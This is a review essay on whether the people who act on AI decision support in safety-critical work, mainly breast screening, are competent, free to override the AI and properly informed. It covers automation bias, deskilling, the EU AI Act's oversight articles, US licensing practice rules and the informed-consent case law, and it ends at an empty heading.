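# Human competence and informed consent when AI advises on safety-critical decisions

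## Who decides, who is affected, and how automated advice misleads

Doctors, pilots, plant operators, drivers and soldiers now take advice from AI systems on safety-critical decisions, meaning those where an error can cause death, injury or major damage. This software, called decision support, offers a warning, prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals, airlines and regulators rely on that person to catch the software's mistakes. Whether the person can do so depends on what they know, how much practice they have kept up and how free they are to disagree. The people at risk may not know that software had any part in the decision.

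In breast screening, an AI tool can mark suspicious areas on a mammogram and give the radiologist a risk score. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented but realistic session in which a radiologist has a long list of examinations to read. The tool marks nothing on one of them, and the radiologist signs it off as negative without a close look. The tool has missed a small spiculated mass, a lump with fine spikes at its edge that often turns out to be cancer. In another example, the tool highlights a lesion but scores it as low-risk. The radiologist drops an initial worry about the lesion's spiky edge and reports it as probably benign, but a later biopsy finds invasive cancer.

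The radiologist is the operator, the person who acts on the AI's output. The woman is the affected person, who bears the risk of the decision without making it. An overseer's job is to watch an AI system and to correct or stop it. The operator often does this job, but a screening service might give it to a senior colleague who follows recall rates across thousands of examinations. The employer buys the tool and sets the pace of reading. The developer trains the model and issues new versions.

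A tool can mislead a radiologist in a particular case and still improve the average result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the standard method, in which two radiologists read every examination. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

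### Three questions about the human check

Is the person qualified? Can the person challenge the output? Has somebody told each party the system's limits?

A qualified person is competent, meaning they have the knowledge, skill and current practice needed to do a task and to judge the AI's output on it. A licence is weak evidence of current practice. Unaided performance, or how well a person does the task without the AI, is a more direct test.

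To challenge an AI's output, people need time, information, authority and means. An override is a decision by the operator or overseer that departs from the AI's output, and a formal right to override is of little use without time, information and means. Information is often the hardest of these to supply. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals had installed. An outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, which doctors could not have noticed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. As for means, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* recalls the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An automatic system pushed the nose down in error, and the pilots lacked adequate training in switching it off. Even small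 obstacles can make people less likely to override an AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, gives developers the first duty to address a system's limits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* would require developers to disclose every known limit on where a system applies and retrain operators at each software update. It would also require a demonstration before use that operators can spot a failing system and take over in the time available. EU rules on human oversight include related requirements.

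### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows automated advice that is wrong, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. The radiologist who trusted the low score made a commission error, while signing off the unmarked mammogram was an omission error.

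*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of dangerous drug orders. Correct software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition with no software. Such omissions were somewhat more common than commissions, in which participants followed incorrect advice, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the test conditions. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* offers some support for this pattern, citing reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

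Complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it has been reliable so far. A plant operator who copies a temperature into the log every hour without noticing that it is climbing has become complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found complacency in both novices and experts, mainly when they had other tasks to attend to. It concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Conti and colleagues nevertheless put training high on their list of remedies. Bengio and colleagues note that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, which suggests that an employer can do more than issue warnings. One option is cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think for themselves, such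 as recording a judgement before seeing the AI's. The MASAI readers did something similar by first looking at each examination without the tool's marks.

### Ignoring good advice

Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Pilots show it when they climb at once in response to a genuine collision warning, and when they disconnect an autopilot that is responding to a broken sensor. Someone who is too wary of automation bias will reject bad advice but also good advice. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of useful automation "disuse". Disuse is also a safety problem, because a patient's cancer goes untreated whether the radiologist trusted a tool that missed it or overruled a tool that found it.

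Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, show how hard it is to tell disuse from good judgement. They took past mammograms from 50,000 women in the English screening programme, replaced the second human reader with Google's AI tool, and had pairs of specialists settle the cases that needed a further decision. The pairs overruled the tool on 93 women whom it had rightly picked out, most of whose cancers had been found only later. This was not necessarily disuse, because the tool had pointed to the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women for whom experts had marked the true site of the cancer. The same round of decisions also raised the share of cancer-free women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%, or about 3,900 fewer needless recalls. A needless recall and a late diagnosis are not equal harms, so the counts alone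 do not show whether the specialists struck the right balance.

Conti and colleagues describe algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake go back to human judgement even where the algorithm does better overall. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why access to GPT-4 improved the physicians' scores so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or prompted the model poorly.

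### Why automation weakens the people who back it up

Automated advice can also do harm gradually through deskilling, which is a decline in unaided performance after a period of working with automation. For example, an endoscopist used to a tool that highlights polyps may find fewer of them when the tool is off.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic account of the problem, predates modern AI and deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

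Taking over from automation requires skills that the operator no longer uses. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. Such a person cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades, because people best recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

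Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. If designers installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the human monitor has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. So the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that was not possible, simulator practice in general strategies, because operators cannot rehearse unknown faults.

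Bainbridge argues from plant experience and other people's laboratory results, and gives no figure for how fast skill fades. The argument also doesn't fit decision support exactly, since a radiologist with an AI tool still looks at images all day, whereas a plant monitor may rarely touch the controls. Search is the part of the radiologist's work most at risk, because the tool does it first. Bainbridge did consider computers that only advise, and remarked that an operator who follows such advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

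Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, described a much faster loss, that of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on, what it means and what is likely to come next. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) set out what she calls the automation conundrum, in which operators become less aware and less likely to take over successfully as more automation is added to a system and as that automation becomes more reliable. Her *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists the causes as lapses of vigilance that come with trust, changes in the feedback that reaches the operator, and the shift from doing a task to passively following it. Even a perfectly trained pilot can lose situation awareness during a single flight, so refresher courses, which address much of Bainbridge's concern, do little to prevent this loss.

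People are also bad at noticing their own loss of awareness. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness barely matched objective measures. It also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported growing complacent.

Automation can still improve safety overall, because a system that fails rarely enough can prevent more accidents than its overseers' inattention allows. But if the conundrum holds, better AI makes people less effective as a backup, and an employer who counts on both a reliable machine and a fully vigilant overseer will overestimate how safe the two are together.

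### Telling people and asking them

Disclosure means telling people that AI is in use, or what its limits are, without asking their permission. Informed consent is voluntary permission from a capable person who knows what matters to the choice and can refuse. A notice about AI in a mammography clinic's waiting room is disclosure. It can contribute to consent only if patients can refuse the use of AI and still have their mammograms.

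Many real arrangements fall somewhere in between. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a study at NHS Grampian in Scotland. Over about seven months of 2023, 17,421 women attended screening and 93 of them, roughly one in 190, opted out. Those 93 used a power to refuse, but we cannot tell from the figure how many of the others had considered doing so.

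The operator, by contrast, needs information to catch errors, and that calls for detail of little use to most patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer release of one mammography tool. The newer release gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. The share of these cancers scoring 9 or less therefore fell by half, so a radiologist who had learned how to interpret a 9 would have to relearn it. Location can matter as much as version. When Google's tool ran at 12 NHS sites, the data differed enough from earlier data that its threshold needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

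It is more useful for the woman to know that software plays a part, who makes the decision, what a missed cancer or a false alarm would mean for her, and whether she can choose to have only humans read her scan. Briefing the radiologist does not inform her, and the radiologist still needs to be competent even if she signs a consent form. Some affected people cannot be asked for consent, such as an unconscious patient or a pedestrian in the path of an automated car. They have to be protected by the operator's competence and by rules that bind the employer and the developer.

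### Kinds of evidence

| Kind | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rules | What developers, employers and operators must do | A duty on paper gives nobody the skill or time to carry it out |
| Ethical and legal argument | What people owe one another, and why | Opponents may reject the premises, and argument cannot settle how people behave |
| Formal models | What follows from stated error rates and assumptions | The answer is only as good as the inputs, and good measurements are scarce |
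| Controlled experiments, including vignette studies, in which participants judge written or simulated cases | Whether advice changes decisions | Many use a simulated AI with far too many errors, and no real patient is at risk |
| Field studies | What happens in ordinary work | A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the AI with everything else that changed |
| Accident investigations | How a failure unfolded, step by step | They start from failures, so they give no failure rate, and investigators know how the story ends |
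| Surveys | What people know, want and report doing | People may act differently from what they tell a pollster |

The evidence of harm also comes from much smaller studies than the evidence of benefit. MASAI randomised more than 100,000 women, whereas the main studies of harm in the review by Sánchez involved 27 radiologists, 10 screen readers and 19 endoscopists. In the mammography experiment with the 27 radiologists, 12 of 40 test suggestions were wrong, far more than a working system would produce. Sánchez warns against being reassured by the limited evidence of harm, because researchers usually design trials to be large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm.

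## Legal and licensing rules on competence

A rule on competence is evidence of what a legislature or regulator demands and assumes. When EU lawmakers gave people the power to override certain AI systems, they assumed that a trained person can recognise a wrong output. Only experiments and field studies can test that assumption. Rules matter in practice because they determine what a hospital or an airline must spend money on. They also vary widely in precision. US regulators tell a reactor operator how many shifts to work each quarter, while the EU AI Act requires employers to appoint overseers with the "necessary" competence without specifying how much that is.

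### What the developer must supply

The AI Act became law in 2024 and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and some systems used in policing, recruitment and electricity supply. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". In breast screening, the deployer is the hospital or screening service.

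*Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, the accuracy deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create a danger. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance on particular groups of people. They must describe the oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs, and any performance changes the provider planned at the outset.

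Good instructions would tell a screening service how many cancers the tool misses at a given threshold and on which makes of scanner the developer tested it. But Article 13 covers informing the deployer, so the radiologist learns the limits only if the service passes them on. Providers also cannot warn of limits they never looked for. Article 13 has no equivalent of the retraining after updates in the HFES guardrails, so a provider could describe a new scoring scale in the instructions and leave each hospital to make sure its radiologists relearn what a score of 9 means.

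The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Providers must also deliver each system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

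Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but on this point it requires only that providers enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system. Awareness may offer little protection, because the 2010 review of complacency research concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. A radiologist who knows about the bias could still miss a cancer that the system failed to mark.

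The stop button suits some systems better than others. Stopping a robot arm may end the danger, but switching off a mammography tool leaves a woman who may have cancer and a radiologist who must read her scan alone. Her safety then depends on how well the radiologist reads it, which the provider can't build into the product.

Article 14 of the AI Act prescribes a number of people for only one use, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example from their faces on camera. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. A false match in these fields could deprive someone of their liberty. No such rule applies to breast screening.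 Screening services adopted double reading without the AI Act, and Article 14 does not prevent them from replacing one of the two readers with software.

### What the employer must supply

Finding a competent person is the employer's job. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires a deployer to use a high-risk system in line with its instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. Competence and training concern whether the person is qualified, while authority and support affect whether that person can challenge the output. A sensible reading of "support" would include enough time, although the article does not mention it.

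The article gives no measure of any of these. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they could cope while an automated component is unavailable. A hospital could appoint a radiologist who was excellent in 2024 but has read every mammogram since with the AI tool switched on, without checking whether they can still read one unaided.

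One argument for leaving this open is that the same article has to cover a triage nurse, a border guard and a grid engineer, and a fixed number of training hours would suit hardly any of them. Lawmakers also chose to preserve the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. As a result, two hospitals with the same tool can set very different standards, and an inspector who thinks one of them is too low has no numerical minimum to cite.

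Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to many more workplaces because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. Under the new text, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers explained that the old duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

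*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the new wording as less of a strict obligation to reach a measurable level. Employers must still take account of their staff's experience and training, the setting, and the people on whom they use the system. A short online course might therefore be enough for an office chatbot but not for a sepsis alarm. However, an employer accused of doing too little can now argue that the law does not require a particular result. The change matters more because Article 4 is the only one of these four articles that already applies.

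### Delays and gaps in coverage

The amending regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for products covered by Annex I on 2 August 2027. Many safety-critical systems fall under Annex I, and Articles 13, 14 and 26 will never apply directly to some of them.

| AI system | Place in the Act | When Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply |
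|---|---|---|
| Emergency patient triage, electricity supply, policing and other listed uses | Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside certification, and some other products | Annex I, Section A | From 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft and machinery | Annex I, Section B | Not directly; sector laws are to include similar requirements for the system itself |
| Purely military systems | Outside the Act | They do not apply |

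Many medical tools will still be exempt in August 2028, because the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only once its design changes significantly. Developers can keep selling new units of the same type and model, and the hospitals that use them are also exempt. A developer that reworks its model every year may lose the exemption quickly if regulators treat the new version as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

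The same amendment moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must write the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028. These include the substance of Articles 13 and 14, together with four other articles on matters such as quality management and incident reporting. They do not include Article 26, so manufacturers will have to build machines that people can oversee, but the list does not require factory owners to assign somebody competent to oversee them. General workplace safety law may fill the gap, though it was not written with automation bias in mind.

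The amendment also clarified when an AI component counts as a "safety component", which can determine whether it is high-risk. Under the new definition, software intended solely to assist the user has no safety function, but it can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. Decision support is a borderline case, so developers have a reason to describe their products as assistance. Developers of mammography tools gain little from this, because those tools are medical devices in their own right.

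Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on late technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU recognises in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. The German standards body DIN published a draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October. The draft has sections on how fast an overseer must react, overload, and cases where nobody could step in quickly enough.

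The draft standard also separates awareness of automation bias from testing for it. If the final standard keeps a demanding test, developers would have to find out whether overseers catch wrong outputs, which is a much better safeguard than reminding them that they might miss some. The draft includes competency requirements for people who review biometric matches. Its table of contents has no such heading for other overseers, perhaps because the standard is mainly for providers and Article 26 applies to deployers.

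### Licences that count practice

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactor operators, measures practice directly. *Subpart F* in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, requires power-reactor operators to actively do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete at least 40 hours under a licensed operator's direction, in the position they are returning to, before resuming work, including a full tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift.

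To keep their licence, operators must work the shifts and also complete a requalification programme every two years or less, with a written examination and an annual operating test. In the standard programme, they practise start-up, shutdown and emergencies such as a loss of coolant or electrical power every year. They practise handling a malfunction in an automatic control system at least every two years. They can use a simulator if it behaves like their plant, and supervisors watch how they perform. The NRC can approve a different programme if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of what the job demands.

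This is close to what Bainbridge recommended for automated plants, although the regulation lists only faults that engineers already know about.

The equivalent period for US airline pilots is much shorter. Under the eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, pilots may serve on a type of airliner only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type, or in a suitable simulator, in the preceding 90 days.

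A regulator can track how often people practise without checking the skill that matters. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, worried about errors in manual flying, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient in manual flight, and could not easily determine how often they flew manually. Pilots could comply with the rule on take-offs and landings without anyone knowing how well they could fly when the autopilot disconnected.

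Some evidence supports counting recent practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual precision approach better than total experience did. But the nuclear regulation doesn't explain why seven shifts are enough, and no regulator has tested the requirement against a control group that doesn't work the shifts. Reactor operators also have written procedures, colleagues in the room and automatic protection systems, any of which could contribute more to a good safety record than the seven shifts do.

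### What a rule for AI overseers would have to count

Hours on shift would be a poor measure of competence for someone who works with AI. A radiologist can read mammograms with an AI tool for 60 hours and never have to search an unmarked image. US mammography rules require doctors to interpret at least 960 examinations in 24 months to stay qualified. That count made sense when reading a mammogram always meant searching it, but the rules don't distinguish between examinations read with and without software.

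A better rule would count the cases that a person judges before seeing the AI's output. If the tool stayed off for those cases, some cancers might be missed, since AI support raised cancer detection in the MASAI trial. If the person instead recorded a judgement and then turned on the tool, they would still get the practice and the woman would still get the benefit of the software. This would take longer, so employers who bought the tool to save time would save less of it.

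Even a large number of unaided cases may include few that test a person's ability to detect a serious problem. Fewer than one in a hundred women who attend breast screening have cancer, so a radiologist could easily read 100 examinations without seeing a case. Tests would therefore need to use past cases with known answers, including many cancers, much as a simulator can produce a loss of coolant on demand. They would also have to score false alarms as well as detections, because a radiologist could avoid missing any cancers by recalling every woman.

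Gan and Gan argue that practice rules should secure a stated result, that staff can detect enough errors unaided until help arrives. An employer would have to specify which error its staff must be able to catch, how often they must catch it and how long they might have to manage alone. It would also need to maintain the skill in advance, because training that begins when the AI fails comes too late for the first patients. They warn that course hours and compulsory clicks do not prove that anyone has learned anything.

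Some people who perform well in unaided tests still defer to an AI's answers when they seem confident, so a rule would also need tests with the AI on and some of its answers deliberately wrong. A pass should lapse after a long absence, or after an update that changes what the output means. Some of the necessary records may already exist, since Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Depending on what the system records, these logs could show how often each overseer departs from its advice, but not whether the overseer was right.

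### Aviation and nuclear regulators on AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its approach to AI in a series of concept papers, which are guidance, not law. It distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that cooperates with a person, and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The latest proposed issue extends the guidance to advanced automation. A pilot who receives advice needs to be able to judge it, but for a remote supervisor, noticing in time that something needs judging may be harder than judging it. A licence based on take-offs and landings would give an airline little evidence that a supervisor can notice in time.

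Binding rules will have to come through aviation law. The amending regulation widened the Commission's duty to take account of the AI Act's high-risk requirements when it writes rules for civil aviation. Regulators already license pilots, so licensing is an obvious place to require practice both with and without AI.

US nuclear regulation takes a different approach for some new reactors and reduces the operator's safety role. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the NRC's new Part 53 covers plants designed to meet safety criteria without relying on human action to deal with accidents. "Generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones at these plants, but § 53.815 of the eCFR still requires their employers to run training and examination programmes, including continuing training.

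Although Part 53 is not an AI rule, its logic would apply well to AI. If a developer or employer wants credit for a human check in its safety case, it should have to show that the human can perform the check. Otherwise, it should have to prove that the system is safe enough without the check. Much AI oversight currently meets neither requirement. A person is formally in charge, but nobody measures what that person can catch.

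The NRC also hosts HFES's *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-slide summary for high-consequence industries. It is not NRC policy. HFES warns that people cannot effectively overcome an AI's limits once they are out of the loop. It recommends testing the human and the AI together and giving the system a safe fallback state. Training overseers more thoroughly would meet only part of that advice, because it does little to preserve situation awareness.

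### When reviewable advice escapes regulation

US medical-device law relies heavily on the clinician. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some clinical decision support software has not counted as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. To qualify, the software must use medical information to support or advise a health professional, and it must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

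A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion could qualify for the exemption. A mammography tool does not qualify because it analyses images. FDA guidance, revised in January 2026, calls for a plain-language explanation of how the software reaches its recommendations and what data it is based on. Software for urgent decisions fits the exemption poorly because a doctor who must act within minutes has no time to review the recommendation independently.

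The test depends on what the software makes possible and what its developer intends. Nobody has to show that doctors carry out the review, or that they would spot a mistake if they did. The review is realistic for a simple program that applies a published guideline, because a doctor can compare the recommendation with the guideline. Reviewing the output of a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of variables is much harder. A clear description of the model's method might help a doctor decide whether to trust it in general, but give little help in judging its recommendation for a particular patient.

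The exemption therefore removes the regulator's check in exactly the cases where it relies on the doctor to check the software. That may be a reasonable trade for low-risk software, which would otherwise reach doctors late or never. But the legal justification for not regulating the product then rests partly on the doctor's competence, which the exemption's test does not measure.

### Protection for people who override

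Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act provide for people to have the power to override an AI system, but do not explicitly protect those who use that power. Neither article forbids an employer from disciplining a radiologist whose overrides slow down the reading list, or shields the radiologist from a lawsuit if the tool turns out to have been right. A radiologist could plausibly argue that an employer who punishes honest disagreement has not really granted the "authority" that Article 26 requires, but an explicit rule would probably be more reassuring to employees.

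The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. Someone who overrides an AI recommendation isn't reporting a breach, so this protection can help them only if the dispute becomes a complaint about the employer's compliance with the Act.

US aviation and nuclear law have long allowed departures from the rules in an emergency. The pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft and may depart from the flight rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. A nuclear plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if it must act at once to protect the public and no adequate permitted action is apparent. At minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. These provisions predate modern AI and protect people mainly against the charge of breaking the regulator's rules. They do not settle what an employer may do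 about someone who often disagrees with a computer.

A workable law might forbid employers to penalise someone for overriding AI advice if the override was reasonable given the information available at the time and the person recorded the reason. Complete immunity would go too far, because overriding good advice can also kill people. Employers could still retrain someone whose overrides were usually wrong.

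## Informed consent: legal and ethical arguments

Competence rules protect patients without involving them. A hospital can train its radiologists well and support their right to override the software without telling the woman having the mammogram about any of it. Informed consent would give her a part in the decision.

Valid consent has five elements: the patient has the capacity to decide, is told what matters to the choice, understands it, chooses voluntarily and gives permission. A woman who signs a form that mentions "AI-assisted analysis" has given permission, but she may not have understood the phrase, and her choice is hardly voluntary if the clinic would turn her away for crossing it out.

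People also use "consent" for different things. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* distinguishes permission for the treatment from the question of whether AI's part in the advice matters to that decision, and from the lawful use of the patient's data. Someone can agree to a scan and to the storage of the images without learning that software will score them. Most of the dispute is about whether to disclose AI's part in the advice.

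### What a doctor must tell a patient

Cohen (2020) explains in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that US states divide roughly evenly between two legal tests for what doctors must tell patients. Under the physician-based test, which the Kansas Supreme Court stated in *Natanson v. Kline* in 1960, doctors must disclose what a reasonable practitioner would disclose in similar circumstances. Under the patient-based test, they must disclose whatever is material, meaning what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant in deciding whether to accept the treatment. The leading case for the patient-based test is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a young man had back surgery without being told that it could paralyse him.

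Both tests are hard to apply to new technology. Doctors have no settled custom of discussing AI with patients, so a court applying the physician-based test has little evidence of standard practice to rely on. Under the patient-based test, the court must decide which worries about AI are reasonable, and it can't fully determine that by surveying actual patients.

A patient who sues must prove that the doctor did not disclose a risk, that the risk came about, and that the patient, or a prudent person in the same position, would probably have refused if told. An emergency can excuse the doctor's failure to disclose. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, which leaves out much of diagnosis. French law makes proof easier for patients because the doctor has to show that the patient received the information, according to *Liability of Health Professionals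 Using Sensors, Telemedicine and Artificial Intelligence*.

Cohen concludes that US doctors generally do not have to reveal that AI helped them form a recommendation. A doctor choosing a treatment may draw on a half-remembered lecture, a colleague's habits, a journal article and the last 30 patients, and the law doesn't require the doctor to disclose all of that. If AI is one more input of this kind, doctors don't have to disclose it either. Cohen then looks for better analogies in three groups of cases where some courts have required more disclosure.

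### Experience, substitutes and conflicts of interest

In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a patient became quadriplegic after aneurysm surgery by a surgeon who had not disclosed how little experience he had with the operation. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a reasonable patient would have considered his inexperience material to the decision to consent. A doctor using AI can also lack relevant expertise. IDx-DR, which the FDA allowed on the market in 2018, screens for diabetic eye disease in clinics without an eye specialist, so the doctor using it may be unable to check the result.

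Most courts have held that doctors need not volunteer their inexperience. The Connecticut case *DeGennaro v. Tandon* may be a closer match for AI. A dentist had used unfamiliar equipment in an office that was not ready for business, and the court considered this material to the patient's choice. A radiologist in the first week with a new scoring scale is also using an unfamiliar tool.

Patients have also won rulings about who treated them. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man said he had asked for a particular urologist, whose colleagues operated on him while that urologist was off duty. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that patients have a right to know who will operate. If hospital staff adopt an AI's diagnosis automatically, the AI has arguably replaced the doctor the patient agreed to see. The analogy weakens as the doctor contributes more to the diagnosis. The case also concerned surgery,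 where patients more strongly expect the person they chose to do the work.

In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without first telling him of a plan to develop a cell line from it. California's Supreme Court ruled that doctors must disclose personal interests, unrelated to the patient's health, that may affect their judgement. Hospitals usually buy AI to improve care, so comparing their use of it to *Moore* often fails. The comparison works better if a hospital adopts software that steers doctors towards cheaper treatment, although courts have only occasionally accepted similar claims about insurers' financial incentives.

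Cohen finds a duty to disclose the use of AI plausible in four situations: the patient asks about AI and gets a misleading answer, the AI in effect makes the decision, the hospital uses the AI for a goal that conflicts with the patient's health, or the doctor has no good reason to believe that it works. The doctor need not understand the model to have a good reason, because regulatory review or trial results can supply one, as they do for many drugs. If the law is to change, Cohen would extend disclosure to cases where the doctor lacks such a reason or is not free to disregard the AI, for example because an insurer will pay only for the treatment the AI recommends.

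A doctor can have apparently good reasons to trust a tool and still be wrong, as doctors who relied on the faulty sepsis model were, and would then have no reason to warn anyone. The hospital is better placed to discover the fault. In *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), staff moved an injured child using a ventilator that was in the hospital for a sales demonstration. The ventilator failed, and the child died soon afterwards. A Utah appeals court held that a hospital should have its own duty to obtain consent when it authorises unfamiliar equipment. The ruling has had little influence, but its reasoning would also fit a hospital that starts using an AI tool it has not tested locally.

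### Notice or permission

Hospitals can tell patients more than the law requires. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, note that doctors seldom discuss older aids such as automatic electrocardiogram readers, but many patients say that AI involvement would change how they think about their care. According to Stanford Health Policy's summary (2025), their framework covers only tools with human oversight because autonomous AI is rare in health care. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* describes the framework's two factors as the risk of physical harm and how far patients can act on what they are told.

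If software recommends surgery over monitoring for prostate cancer, an error could do serious harm and the patient can get another opinion, so both factors favour asking for consent. A tool that transcribes the appointment poses less physical risk, but the patient can easily decline it, so a notice with a chance to object seems enough. A faulty sepsis alarm can kill, but a patient can do very little after learning that the ward uses one.

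Mello and colleagues argue that disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. However, if disclosure depends partly on what patients can do in response, a hospital that abolishes its human-only option also weakens its reason to tell patients about the AI. The framework partly addresses this by calling for openness about AI across the organisation and for patient involvement in governing it, even where nobody has to mention a tool at the bedside.

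Stacey Kusterbeck reports on a framework that distinguishes more sharply between notice and consent. The choice depends on how autonomous the tool is, how much clinical risk it introduces and whether its suggestion changes the care plan. If the plan does not change, the patient may not need to know, but a significant change calls for formal consent. This approach would miss many of the worst errors. When the mammography tool failed to mark the spiculated mass, the woman was harmed because her care did not change.

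The qualitative study *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* proposes assent, a middle step that requires more than a notice but less than full informed consent. Assent could suit a mammography service, where a signed form for each algorithm would be excessive but a poster in the waiting room would give patients no real chance to object.

### Do doctors wrong patients by keeping quiet?

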